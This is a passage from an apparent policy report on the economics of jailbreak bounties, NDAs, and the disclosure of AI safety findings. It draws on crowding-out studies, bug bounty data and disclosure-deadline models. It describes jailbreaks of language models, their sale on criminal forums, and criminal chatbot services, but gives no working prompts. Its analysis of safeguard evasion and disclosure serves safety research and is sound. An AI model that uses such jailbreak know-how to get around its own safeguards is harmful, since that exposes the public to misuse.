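IZA World of Labor attributes much of the conflict with earlier findings to method. The studies that found harm mostly asked people what they would do, or used subjects who knew that researchers were watching. The field trials counted actual donations from people who didn't know they were in a study. This is a good reason to trust the trials about blood, but it is less reassuring about safety findings, because Bénabou and Tirole expect payment to do damage when people are being watched, and a researcher who publishes under her own name has an audience.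 Most of the rewards in the trials also weren't cash, and many blood drives gave them to anyone who turned up, which makes them very different from a $50,000 prize for a universal jailbreak.

The trials did show a drawback of rewards that has nothing to do with weaker motives. In northern Ohio, Red Cross blood drives that offered rewards drew some of their extra donors from neighboring drives that offered none. Researchers who looked only at the unrewarded drives could easily have mistaken this diversion for crowding out.

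The best quantitative evidence for the theory comes from laboratory psychology. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, combined 128 studies of how long people kept at an activity when they were free to stop. Rewards modestly reduced that time, by 0.40 standard deviations when given for taking part, 0.36 for finishing and 0.28 for doing well.

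Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, looked at performance instead, in 183 studies with 212,468 people. People who enjoyed a task did better at it whether or not there was an incentive, with correlations of roughly 0.21 to 0.45. This link was weaker when the incentive depended directly on performance, which Cerasoli and colleagues liken to crowding out. But a weaker link doesn't mean that performance fell, and they conclude that enjoyment and incentives need not conflict. They also found that incentives better predicted how much people did, while enjoyment better predicted how well they did it. If that holds for AI testing, a bounty that pays per report should bring in more reports but do little for the careful write-ups that other researchers learn from.

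Economists have mostly run field experiments, and they have found smaller effects. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies. The average partial correlation between incentives and performance was only 0.046. Researchers were almost three times as likely to publish a significant positive estimate as an insignificant one, and correcting for this lowered the average to about 0.02. For charity and other prosocial behavior, the estimate was −0.022, with a confidence interval from −0.090 to 0.046. The size of the reward made no difference on average, contrary to what Gneezy and Rustichini had found.

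The near-zero average gives little support to either economists who expect money to improve performance or psychologists who expect it to do harm. It could mean that payment rarely matters much, or that it encourages some people and discourages about as many others, as in the example with the 100 researchers. Cala and colleagues add that measurement error and small samples may have hidden real effects. They also note that none of the earlier meta-analyses in psychology corrected for publication bias, so the figures from Deci and colleagues may be too large.

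Some individual experiments hold up well. Chao (2017), in *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, found that thank-you gifts could discourage donors, and Holzmeister and colleagues replicated the work in 2024. Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, had 2,058 people in rural Senegal play two donation games with real money. In one game, giving earned a private reward up to a threshold. People who already gave more than the threshold had no ordinary financial reason to change, since extra donations beyond it earned nothing in either game, but they gave 13% less in the rewarded game. The most generous donors cut back the most, and the drop was larger when the rewarded game came after the unrewarded one.

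When the rewarded game came first, there was no strong decline after the reward was removed. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, report a similar result from experiments in which 2,894 farmers, fishers and other users of natural resources made 44,540 conservation decisions. Payments increased conservation on average, and people did not conserve less after the payments ended. The researchers caution that methodological weaknesses in the experiments make it uncertain how far the result applies elsewhere.

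Crowding out seems to be real but far from general. Deci's original claim, that people do less after the money stops, has held up less well outside the laboratory than inside it. The Senegal result should worry AI companies most, because it concerns people who were already giving freely when payment was introduced. Researchers who post jailbreaks for free are in much the same position, and because they are a small group, they could share much less without noticeably changing the average across everyone.

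### What the theory predicts for safety findings

Much of the reward for publishing a jailbreak is public credit, so the signaling explanation could apply strongly, depending on what the credit is for. A payment casts doubt on whether a researcher acted in the public interest, but it doesn't hurt her reputation for being good at breaking AI models. A large bounty from a leading company is even evidence of that skill, which the signaling model has no term for. Security researchers probably want both kinds of credit, and the more they want to look skilled, the less payment should crowd out their wish to share.

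The effect also depends on which act the company pays for. In the worked example the money rewarded publication, but an AI bounty usually rewards a private report. A researcher who publishes for free when she could have claimed a bounty is visibly turning down money, which should make her look more generous. Leitschuh's refusal of Zoom's bounty and Finisterre's refusal of DJI's both had this effect. The signaling theory therefore gives no clear reason to expect less publication from people who stay outside a paid program. It does predict that some public-spirited people will stop sending private reports, because observers may assume they did it for the money. The norms explanation gives more reason to expect less sharing, because once companies openly buy findings, giving one away may start to feel like working for free.

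Even large payments may weaken the wish to share. Bénabou and Tirole show that a good deed starts to look greedy when the payment reaches what the person's time is worth. For a skilled security researcher, that could be thousands of dollars for a few weeks of testing. A bounty that roughly covers the researcher's time might therefore do more harm than either a token gift or a very large prize, although nobody seems to have tested this on researchers.

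In several situations the theory predicts little or no crowding out:

- The researcher would never have looked at the model without the prize, so there was no unpaid motive to lose.
- The money comes as a surprise after publication. A company that announced such awards in advance would lose this advantage, because researchers would come to expect them.
- The reward is praise or public thanks, which in Deci's third experiment kept interest up.
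- Observers can tell who took the money and who did not, so unpaid researchers keep their credit.

The effect of a flat fee is less certain. The early experiments suggested that only pay tied to performance reduced people's interest in a task, but in the 1999 meta-analysis by Deci and colleagues, interest fell most when people were rewarded simply for doing the task. A salaried tester might therefore lose interest in unpaid work, as a bounty hunter might.

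A bigger gap is that hardly any of this research measures openness. The studies that Cala and colleagues collected measure grades, games, work and charity, while Deci timed people doing puzzles. In the notation of the earlier test, most of this is evidence about *n*, the number of findings people make, but the view that payment weakens the wish to share is mainly about *p*, the share they publish. A researcher who has lost her enthusiasm might test fewer models but still publish everything she finds. Another might stay enthusiastic about the work but decide that it is foolish to give findings away. Of the activities studied, charity is probably the closest comparison, since publishing also gives something valuable to strangers, and there the corrected effect of payment is about zero. Studies of open-source programmers are a closer match, because the programmers give away their work in public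 and sometimes start being paid partway through.

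## The view that payment brings out findings that would otherwise be lost

Both arguments against payment depend on the assumption that many finders would publish if nobody paid them. Economists and the people who run bounty programs tend to doubt this. They argue that there are many flaws nobody would look for without payment, and that people who do find one may keep it to themselves or sell it to an attacker. If so, the public loses little when a bounty requires an NDA, because the finding would have stayed secret anyway.

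### No More Free Bugs

Security researchers themselves made this case before most software companies paid for reports of flaws. Cisco refused researchers who asked for money, according to Redmond Magazine's *Researchers Seek Cash for Software Flaws* (2007). A few outsiders did pay, including the security company iDefense, which gave Matthew Murphy hundreds of dollars for each of about a dozen flaws he had found. Murphy said the money was no replacement for a full-time job.

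In March 2009, during researcher Charlie Miller's talk at the CanSecWest hacker conference, his colleagues Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov held up a cardboard sign that read "NO MORE FREE BUGS". Until then, according to Threatpost's *No more free bugs for software vendors*, researchers had reported most flaws to the affected companies for free. Some did this work alongside a day job, and others to promote the security firms that employed them. In Kaplan's *Software bug researchers hunt green*, Dai Zovi asked why he should volunteer to find a bug in someone's browser on a "nice, sunny day".

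Miller explained the campaign in *Re: No more free bugs* (2009), which he posted to a security mailing list in April. He supported private reporting to companies but thought they should reward it. He argued that rewards would lead more people to look for flaws and report them, which would benefit the public. He asked readers whether cash or credit in an advisory would turn up more bugs in Internet Explorer. Ideally, he wrote, the big software companies would finance a fund, held by a body such as CERT, to pay independent researchers.

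Joanna Rutkowska, another well-known researcher, replied that nobody was really working for free, because recognition brought researchers legitimate jobs and consulting contracts. She also saw no reason why companies would start paying if the reports stopped. *Hugs Not Bugs* (Sutton, 2009) describes others who objected on moral grounds because they thought researchers had a duty to hand over what they found.

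Large companies did start to pay. Google opened a bounty for its web products in November 2010, and Microsoft followed in 2013. When Miller said the public would be better off, he seems to have meant safer. A company that pays for a report of a flaw and fixes it makes its users safer even if it never tells them about the flaw, so Miller could be right even if bounties reduce open sharing.

### Who buys software flaws

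Companies that fix their own products are only one kind of buyer. Some brokers, such as iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, buy flaws, tell the company that makes the product and sell early information to their subscribers. Other brokers sell to governments, which want flaws for spying or cyberattacks and so prefer that nobody fix them. Criminals buy flaws for theft and extortion.

In *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security* (2012), Schneier described the secret trade in software flaws, in which one hacker had received $250,000 from a US government contractor. He argued that money had changed what finders do. When their main reward was notoriety, they had an obvious reason to publish. Consulting work later gave them a reason to tell the software company first, since clients preferred responsible researchers. Secret buyers instead pay for flaws that stay unknown and unpatched.

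Some sellers would rather withhold a flaw than give it away. The Linux news site LWN reported that the security firm VUPEN had announced two flaws in Microsoft Office 2010 but refused to tell Microsoft what they were unless it paid. VUPEN's chief executive asked why his firm should help improve "paid-for software" for free.

In *Bugs in the Market* (2016), the legal scholars Jay Kesan and Carol Hayes propose a legal, transparent market for software flaws, built around software companies. They want people who find flaws to earn more by getting them fixed than by selling them to secret buyers who would hoard them.

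*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, an economic model of bounties, makes the argument more precise. In the model, a company and a group of hackers race to find a single flaw. The harder each one works relative to the others, the better its chance of finding the flaw first. The company offers a reward for reporting the flaw, and hackers who would earn less by misusing it seek the reward instead, an effect called attack diversion. The reward makes the company's system more secure overall, although it can lead the remaining attackers to work harder.

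The hackers in this model can either report a flaw or misuse it. They have no separate option to publish, and "irresponsible disclosure" falls under misuse. The model is reasonable for studying a company's security, but it can't show whether a bounty keeps findings from the public.

Bounties also probably can't outbid the secret buyers. Exploit brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programs, though for a much narrower range of flaws, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025). *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) adds that higher bounties make reporting more attractive but do not remove what attackers gain from stealth and exclusivity. Bounties are therefore more likely to attract people who already dislike selling in secret, or who have found flaws that brokers don't want.

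### What higher rewards bring in

Economists use the elasticity of supply to measure how strongly people respond to pay. It is the percentage change in what people supply divided by the percentage change in the price. Doubling the price doubles the supply if the elasticity is 1, but adds only about 10% if it is 0.1.

In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) made the first academic estimate of how much bug hunters respond to higher bounties. They used HackerOne's records of more than 50,000 valid reports between 2014 and 2020, and Ng worked for HackerOne. For the median program, which received four valid reports a month, the elasticity of reports with respect to bounties was between 0.1 and 0.2, so a program that doubled its bounties could expect less than one extra report a month. Sridhar and Ng concluded that hackers are largely motivated by things other than money, such as experience,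 reputation or altruism.

The researchers think their estimate is probably too low, because they could not control for how serious each flaw was. HackerOne's program managers also told them that beginners care little about price, while the best hackers, who have more options, care more.

Google's researchers were later able to study serious flaws separately. In July 2024, the company sharply increased the rewards in its main bounty program, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for the most sensitive systems, known as Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it.

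| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | about 37 | about 50 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Bugs from reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |
| Tier 0 bugs | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The overall elasticity is close to Sridhar and Ng's, but the response for the most valuable bugs was far stronger. The confidence interval for Tier 0 is wide because there were few bugs, about six before the reward increase and 20 after it. The overall rise in bugs depended on including cloud products, for which Google launched a separate program that October. When Wang and colleagues left out cloud bugs, the total no longer rose, but the increase in high-value bugs remained.

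Hunters already in the program found more of the valuable bugs after the change, so the money seems to have redirected their effort. The number of newcomers did not clearly rise, but a small group were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that some may have come from other companies' programs, in which case those companies lost some of the work that Google gained. Sridhar and Ng found no significant drop in reports to existing programs when new ones opened on HackerOne, though that is weak evidence about what happens when a company as large as Google triples its top reward.

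These results provide real numbers for the earlier test of whether the public gains from payment. With an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the reward brings in 20% more findings, so the public loses if the published share falls by more than a sixth. For Tier 0 bugs, which increased tenfold, the share could fall by almost nine-tenths without the public losing. The case for payment is therefore strongest for the most serious flaws, as long as the company lets some of them become public.

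However, neither paper measured publication. Both also looked at programs that already paid, so they show what happens when pay goes up, which may differ from what happens when a company starts paying. A first bounty might attract people who would never work for free or, if the results of the small-payment experiments apply here, discourage some who would.

### What bug hunters want

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 bug hunters to list what mattered to them, then asked 159 to rate the items on the list, and finally interviewed 24.

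Bounty hunters' ratings were converted into a score for each benefit of the work. The chance that a hunter would rank one benefit above another is the first benefit's score divided by the sum of the two scores. Money scored highest, at 0.191, followed by learning at 0.170 and enjoyment at 0.140. Altruism scored 0.062 and reputation 0.048. A hunter would therefore rank money above reputation about 80% of the time, but above learning only 53% of the time.

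Eight of the 24 interviewees said something else mattered more to them than money. One reported bugs whether or not the company paid, saying, "I just want to make companies secure." This fits the low elasticities. Money can be the most common motive without determining whether most people send in a report.

The answers on openness are less encouraging. When hunters choose a program, the reward scored 0.120 and permission to publish scored 0.027, so a hunter would rank the reward above permission to publish about 82% of the time. Yet the same hunters rated access to other people's published reports as the third most useful feature of a bounty platform, and 18 of the interviewees said they learned from such reports. If every hunter agrees not to publish, they all lose these reports, even though each gives up little by agreeing.

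Companies also have some reason to want flaws published. Sridhar and Ng cite HackerOne's finding that hackers become much more active in a program once the company starts publishing the flaws they find.

Akgul and colleagues recruited people who already hunted bounties, finding many of them through their public reports on HackerOne and Bugcrowd. People who care mostly about reputation may skip bounties and publish instead, and people who sell to criminals are unlikely to answer a survey about it. The survey's scores are therefore a poor guide to what either group would do.

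### The market for jailbreaks

Apart from the AI companies themselves, the best-documented buyer of jailbreaks is 0DIN, a program run by the software organization Mozilla. It buys flaws in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, much as the Zero Day Initiative buys flaws in other companies' software. Under terms updated in October, 0DIN (2026) pays rewards of up to $15,000 and publishes a flaw once it decides that mainstream models are no longer seriously affected.

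Most jailbreaks earn much less than the maximum. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safety guardrails and $15,000 for extracting the model's internal parameters. The most prolific contributor on 0DIN's leaderboard had made 43 submissions. If each had been a jailbreak that earned $1,000, the total would be $43,000, less than OpenAI's $50,000 prize for a single universal jailbreak in biology. The two programs pay for different things, since an ordinary jailbreak may work for only one kind of request, but the gap makes it hard to speak of a market price.

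Evidence about illegal sales is much thinner. ZeroFox, a company that monitors criminal forums, describes in its *Flash Report* (2026) a seller on Telegram who claimed in June to have jailbreaks for nearly all the major models but gave no prices. A user of another forum said low-cost jailbreaks were on sale through Telegram. ZeroFox warns that it cannot always verify its information.

Most existing prices are for criminal AI services, which customers rent to write scam emails or malicious code. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, reports that these services typically rely on jailbreaks, repackaged commercial models or modified open ones, and describes their prices as "indicative, not definitive". The news site Red Hot Cyber lists prices of 60 to 100 euros a month, with private versions at around 5,000 euros. Researchers who examined more than 200 such services found that the services could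 make up to $28,000 in two months, according to Slashdot's *The Underground World of Black-Market AI Chatbots is Thriving*.

None of these figures shows what a criminal would pay someone for a new jailbreak. A service earned the $28,000 from its customers, and its operator may have found the jailbreak personally or copied it from a public post. A universal jailbreak for dangerous biology might be worth far more to a malicious buyer, but none of these reports gives a price for one.

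The price of an ordinary jailbreak is probably low, partly because criminals can often get one for free. According to ZeroFox, a forum user posted what he said was a complete jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 a day after the model's release. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of 16,106 listings on three underground forums, found skilled users sharing instructions for running uncensored open models, so that others did not need to buy a criminal service. Buyers also have reason to distrust sellers. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes several people who tried to buy access to a criminal model called FraudGPT and were cheated.

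### One finder's decision

Suppose someone has found a universal jailbreak and has three options. All the numbers are invented except the size of the bounty.

- **Publish.** The finder gains a reputation worth $4,000 in future work.
- **Claim the bounty.** The prize is $50,000, but the finder has only a 10% chance of winning it, because someone else may report first or the company may reject the report. The expected value is $5,000. The NDA applies whether or not the company pays.
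- **Sell it illegally.** A criminal offers $15,000, but there is only a 50% chance that he will pay, so the offer is worth $7,500. The finder also has a 5% chance of getting caught, which would cost $60,000 in fines and lost work, or $3,000 on average. That leaves $4,500.

Without the bounty, a finder who cares only about money sells to the criminal. The bounty is worth $500 more to the finder than the sale, on average, so its supporters can fairly say it has kept a dangerous jailbreak away from an attacker. The prize had to be more than $45,000 to do this, because a 10% chance of $45,000 is worth $4,500, the same as the sale.

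But the prize needed to be only $40,000 to be worth more to a finder than publishing. So a bounty large enough to win over someone who would otherwise sell to criminals will also win over someone who would never do that and would otherwise have published. The company can't tell the two apart, so it offers both the same prize and the same NDA.

A third person has not started looking for a jailbreak. Finding one would take $4,700 worth of her working time, which is more than she could gain from publishing or selling it. The bounty is just large enough to make the search worthwhile.

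| Finder | Without the bounty | With the bounty | Effect on public findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would sell to a criminal | Sells it | Reports it privately | None |
| Would never sell | Publishes it | Reports it privately | One fewer |
| Has not started looking | Finds nothing | Finds one and reports it privately | None |

The company learns of three jailbreaks that it would have had to discover some other way, and a criminal doesn't get one of them. These are real benefits, but the public gains nothing from any of the three people. If 10 of every 100 finders would sell and 90 would publish, the bounty keeps 10 jailbreaks from criminals and 90 from the public. With those shares reversed, the bounty would look much better.

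The result depends on the NDA. If the company let finders publish after a fix, and the delay did not reduce how much publishing helped their reputation, claiming the bounty would be worth $9,000 instead of $5,000. The company could then beat the criminal's offer with any prize above $5,000, because the finder would also gain $4,000 from publishing. In this example, permission to publish has the same effect as adding $40,000 to the prize.

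Not all real finders would calculate this way. Someone who dislikes risk might prefer a certain $4,000 to a 10% chance of $50,000, and someone with rent due this month needs cash rather than reputation. Many people would also refuse to sell to a criminal at any price.

### Would unpaid finders sell?

Threatpost's account of the years before 2009 suggests that researchers would report most flaws even without payment. They had few legal ways to earn money from a flaw then, but still gave most of the flaws they found to the companies. The secret market has since grown to the size Schneier described, so the temptation to sell may now be greater.

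More recent evidence comes from curl, a free data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, closed the project's bounty on February 1, 2026, after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. Eleven days later he wrote that the number of reports had fallen but that it was too early to judge. By April reports were arriving at just over twice the 2025 rate, though curl no longer paid for them. In May he described their quality as "way higher than ever before", in a post quoted by Willison (2026).

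Ending the bounty probably did not cause the increase. Almost all the new reports involved AI, and AI tools had improved a great deal over those months. Many reports also described ordinary bugs with no effect on security. In one week in April, curl received seven reports and confirmed one. But the people sending them were not waiting for payment or, as far as anyone can tell, selling the flaws elsewhere. Curl publishes the flaws it confirms.

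AI also weakens the argument that nobody will look for flaws without a large reward. In October 2026, The Hacker News reported that the security company XBOW had used a public OpenAI model to build an attack on the Chrome browser in six days, under a headline that valued the attack at $250,000. The number of software flaws made public each month doubled in 2026, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). When searching costs less, more people can afford to do it out of curiosity or for a smaller prize.

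People who test AI models seem especially likely to do it without pay. In *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study of people who attack language models, most participants said they did it just for fun. Many also worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models openly. But the interviews date from the early days of chatbots, when jailbreaks took less work and had less dangerous uses. Someone who would spend an evening tricking a chatbot for fun might not spend three weeks looking for a universal jailbreak in biology.

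Some finders withhold flaws for reasons other than money. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 leading HackerOne researchers in which nearly a quarter had kept a flaw to themselves because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble. A company could recover many of those findings by promising not to sue.

The evidence that others sell is indirect. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, suggested to Sridhar and Ng that hackers report a flaw when the bounty exceeds what criminals would pay. This would explain why financial companies on HackerOne received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries, since a flaw in a bank is easier to turn into cash. But banks also spend heavily on security, so hackers may find fewer flaws there. Secret sales leave few records, and nobody has a good estimate of how many finders would sell.

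Some people who find a valuable security flaw publish it instead of selling it or reporting it. In July 2026, Poireault interviewed a researcher who had published more than 30 working exploits without first telling the companies affected (*Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*). The exploits became public, but attackers could see them before the companies had a chance to prepare a fix.

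## The view that some findings should stay private

Some findings help attackers more than anyone else, and attackers read public posts. A payment that reduces open sharing of such a finding could leave people safer, although this report has so far mostly treated keeping findings private as a loss. Whether the payment makes people safer depends on which part of the finding stays private and for how long.

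### The dangerous parts of a finding

A jailbreak report usually contains the working prompt, the harmful outputs it produced, and a record of how badly the safeguards failed and how long the developer took to fix them. Anyone who copies the prompt can repeat the attack, and the outputs of a biology jailbreak could be usable instructions for making a pathogen. Customers and lawmakers mainly need the record, which is of little use to a criminal.

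A good fix makes the prompt useless against that model, but harmful outputs, such as instructions for a pathogen, remain just as dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want much more disclosure than most companies now allow, yet even they would let contracts keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential.

Even a record that a finding exists can do harm. If attackers learn that someone has found a universal jailbreak in a particular model before it is fixed, they know that searching there is worth their time. It is harder to say whether a general description of the method is harmful. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that researchers can release a basic idea, detailed results, code or an easy-to-use tool, and that each helps different people. Code mostly helps unskilled attackers, since skilled ones can rebuild it from a description.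 Publication makes the most difference to attackers who can use a finding but could not have made it themselves.

### Why a finder might hold back

The most obvious reason to keep a finding private is that someone could misuse it before it is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack plans. They also say that an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. In their account, neither case involves an attack that began with a researcher's published finding.

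Secrecy also has risks. *Economics of vulnerability disclosure* (Silfversten, Phillips and colleagues, 2018), a study for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, contrasts two cases. Three teams independently discovered Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in nearly all modern computer chips, and the manufacturers coordinated their response before the flaws became public. The costs came mainly from repairs rather than attacks. The study's example of non-disclosure is EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows and which attackers used in the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks.

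A second reason for restraint is that a jailbreak may work on several companies' models. If the finder publishes as soon as one developer has a fix, attackers can use the jailbreak on the others. An embargo therefore has to include every affected developer and give the slower ones time to fix their models. This requires the finder to tell more companies in private, which a bounty's NDA can prevent. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case because the developer cannot update the copies people already have.

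Some flaws also have no complete fix. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that software security is unusual because companies can often patch a flaw fully within weeks. They contrast it with physical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and said the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often just as hard to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, for example, no patch could stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would help misuse more than it would help prevent it.

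That conclusion doesn't fully apply to jailbreaks. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote before ChatGPT, mainly about research that gives people new abilities, such as generating fake text. When a company runs a model on its own servers, a fix reaches every user at once, as it does on a website, but it's unclear how complete the fix can be.

How much secrecy protects people also depends on whether attackers would find the flaw anyway. Barton-Cooper and Gleave counted tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks that came from combining simple, already public techniques. Hiding any one of those jailbreaks would probably achieve little, but hiding one that took an expert three months to find might achieve a lot. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* presents a mathematical model of software updates with a similar result. In that model, a company discloses a flaw by releasing an update, and this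 can be the best policy only when attackers can search for unknown flaws with few resources.

### Test questions that leak

Bad evaluation results are safety findings too, and publishing the full test behind one can make the test less reliable. Developers train models on text from the internet, so questions posted this year may be in next year's training data.

Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions on a 200-question test. Someone then posts 100 of the questions online with their answers, and the next model memorizes them. It gets all 100 right, plus 40 of the 100 it has not seen, so it scores 70% even though its real ability hasn't changed. If the test measures dangerous knowledge, the new score makes the model look more dangerous than it is. It is worse for a model to look safer than it is. A model that has learned to refuse 100 published requests will look safe on a test that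 uses them, even if it would answer the same requests if they were reworded.

Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with detectors. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector was trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make a detector freely available.

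An evaluator that keeps test questions private can still publish the score, the method and a few sample questions, and it can release the rest when a new test replaces the old one. Until then, outsiders have to trust that the hidden questions are good, which is a problem if the evaluator also depends on the developer for money or access.

### How long an embargo should last

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) is the standard economic treatment of flaws that a company can fix. In its model, a body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, decides how long a flaw stays private, and the company decides when to release a patch. The company pays for the patch but bears only part of the harm from attacks, so without a deadline it usually patches later than would be best for society. A publication deadline increases the company's losses from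 waiting, so it patches sooner. But if the company misses the deadline, attackers learn of a flaw they can still exploit.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A patch costs $600,000 if it has to be ready by day 30, $400,000 by day 60, $300,000 by day 90 and $250,000 by day 120. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who have found it themselves do $5,000 of harm a day. If the details become public before the patch is ready, the harm rises to $30,000 a day. The company bears a fifth of the harm, through refunds and lost customers, and its users bear the rest.

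| Publication deadline | Company patches on | Days public but unpatched | Cost of patch | Harm from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | 0 | $250,000 | $600,000 | $850,000 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | 0 | $300,000 | $450,000 | $750,000 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | 0 | $400,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 60 | 30 | $400,000 | $1,050,000 | $1,450,000 |

With no deadline, the company waits until day 120 because that costs it $370,000, including its share of the harm, compared with $460,000 for patching on day 60. A 60-day deadline raises the cost of waiting until day 120 to $670,000, so the company patches on day 60. A 30-day deadline backfires because patching by day 30 would cost the company $630,000, while being a month late costs it only $610,000. It therefore chooses to be late, and its users bear most of the harm from the attacks.

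The 60-day deadline looks best partly because the company can always meet it. Suppose instead that some flaws take 120 days to fix, whatever the company spends. Under the deadline, each of those flaws would be public for 60 days before it was fixed, causing $1.5 million of extra harm, ten times the $150,000 the deadline saves on an ordinary flaw. The deadline would then be worthwhile only if fewer than one flaw in 11 were that hard to fix. A body that could identify these flaws would do better to extend the deadline only for them.

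It could also publish less. Suppose that on day 60 the finder releases only the record, without the prompt or method, and that this raises the harm from $5,000 to $6,000 a day. The extra harm from a hard flaw falls from $1.5 million to $60,000. But the company then has little to fear from publication, so it goes back to patching ordinary flaws on day 120. It would patch them on day 60 only if the bad publicity itself cost it about $2,200 for each day it was late. Redaction therefore works best with companies that care about their reputation for safety, as most AI developers presumably do.

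Arora and colleagues also note that the length of the protected period affects the quality of the patch as well as its speed. This matters for AI safeguards because a hasty fix might block one prompt but miss similar ones.

### Who gains when a bounty keeps flaws private

A disclosure deadline only works if someone is free to publish when it passes. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, argue that software companies would generally prefer that nobody publish, because publication informs attackers and forces the company to pay for a quick patch. A bounty program that prohibits disclosure lets the company keep the finding private.

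Their model has a software company, ethical hackers and malicious hackers. The company first chooses a release date and the size of its bounties, and the hackers then decide how hard to look for flaws. Whenever the company finds it worthwhile to offer bounties, they raise its expected profit. The company also releases its software earlier, with more flaws, because it expects the ethical hackers to find some of them later.

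Ethical hackers gain a legal income, but malicious hackers lose because a higher bounty makes them less likely to find a serious flaw first. Customers get new features sooner, and the bounty hunters give them some protection. However, the product is less secure at first, and the company's control over disclosure makes this harder for customers to see. Gal-Or and colleagues leave open whether society as a whole is better off.

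The model gives only limited support to the claim that bounties are profitable because researchers stay silent. Without a bounty program, the company suffers a loss whenever an ethical hacker publishes a serious flaw without coordinating with it. Gal-Or and colleagues assume that a program eliminates this loss, and the saving is part of the extra profit. But coordinated disclosure would also prevent much of the loss. Since the model doesn't distinguish a 90-day embargo from a permanent ban on publication, it can't show that a company needs the ban to profit from a bounty.

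The earlier release date is the more worrying result for AI. If developers behaved like the company in the model, they might release AI systems with weaker safeguards because they expected bounty hunters to find the gaps. The public would then be exposed to more flaws and, under a strict NDA, know less about them.

### Google's refusal to pay for jailbreaks

Google, by contrast, does not offer bounties for jailbreaks. Google (2023) ruled them out of scope when people use them to produce bad content in their own sessions, saying that its AI products already had a separate channel for reporting such problems. It kept the exclusion when it launched a dedicated AI bounty program in October 2025, which pays up to $20,000 for other kinds of flaws. Google said it did not consider a bounty program "the right format" for problems with what a model writes, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers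 Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

Google's reasons are mainly about diagnosing and fixing problems, and have little to do with secrecy. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google's announcement of the program, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) wrote that the company's in-product feedback tools record details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need these details to diagnose the problem and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". If fixes take that long, many jailbreaks are like the hard flaws in the example, and a 60- or 90-day deadline for publishing full details could do more harm than good.

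Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this. They say that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They also tried Google's reporting tools, a thumbs-down button and a form for reporting unlawful content. The button had labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" but gave no acknowledgement or way to follow up. The form carried a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action. Both were for reporting particular answers and had no place to describe a method.

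Google's point about recording the context makes sense for a user who comes across one bad answer, but it is much weaker for a universal jailbreak, because the finding is the method and a single answer reveals little of it. The dispute over how long fixes take is harder to settle because neither side gives figures. Refusing to pay does not keep jailbreaks private. A finder whom Google has not paid has signed no bounty NDA and, if the feedback button gets no response, may see posting the jailbreak publicly as the only way to get Google's attention.

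### After the fix

Most reasons for restricting a finding no longer apply once every affected developer has fixed the flaw. Attackers can then no longer use it against those models, and publishing it does not put a slower company at risk. Harmful outputs are the main exception. The hazard argument therefore supports withholding those outputs permanently, withholding working prompts until the affected developers have had a reasonable time to act, and delaying even the record of the flaw if news of it would send attackers looking for it.

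The argument for keeping some findings private does not support a permanent ban on mentioning a flaw that no longer exists, though Anthropic's biology bounty forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. A company could defend the ban on other grounds, for instance that it would not run a program without one, but someone would have to show that this is true.

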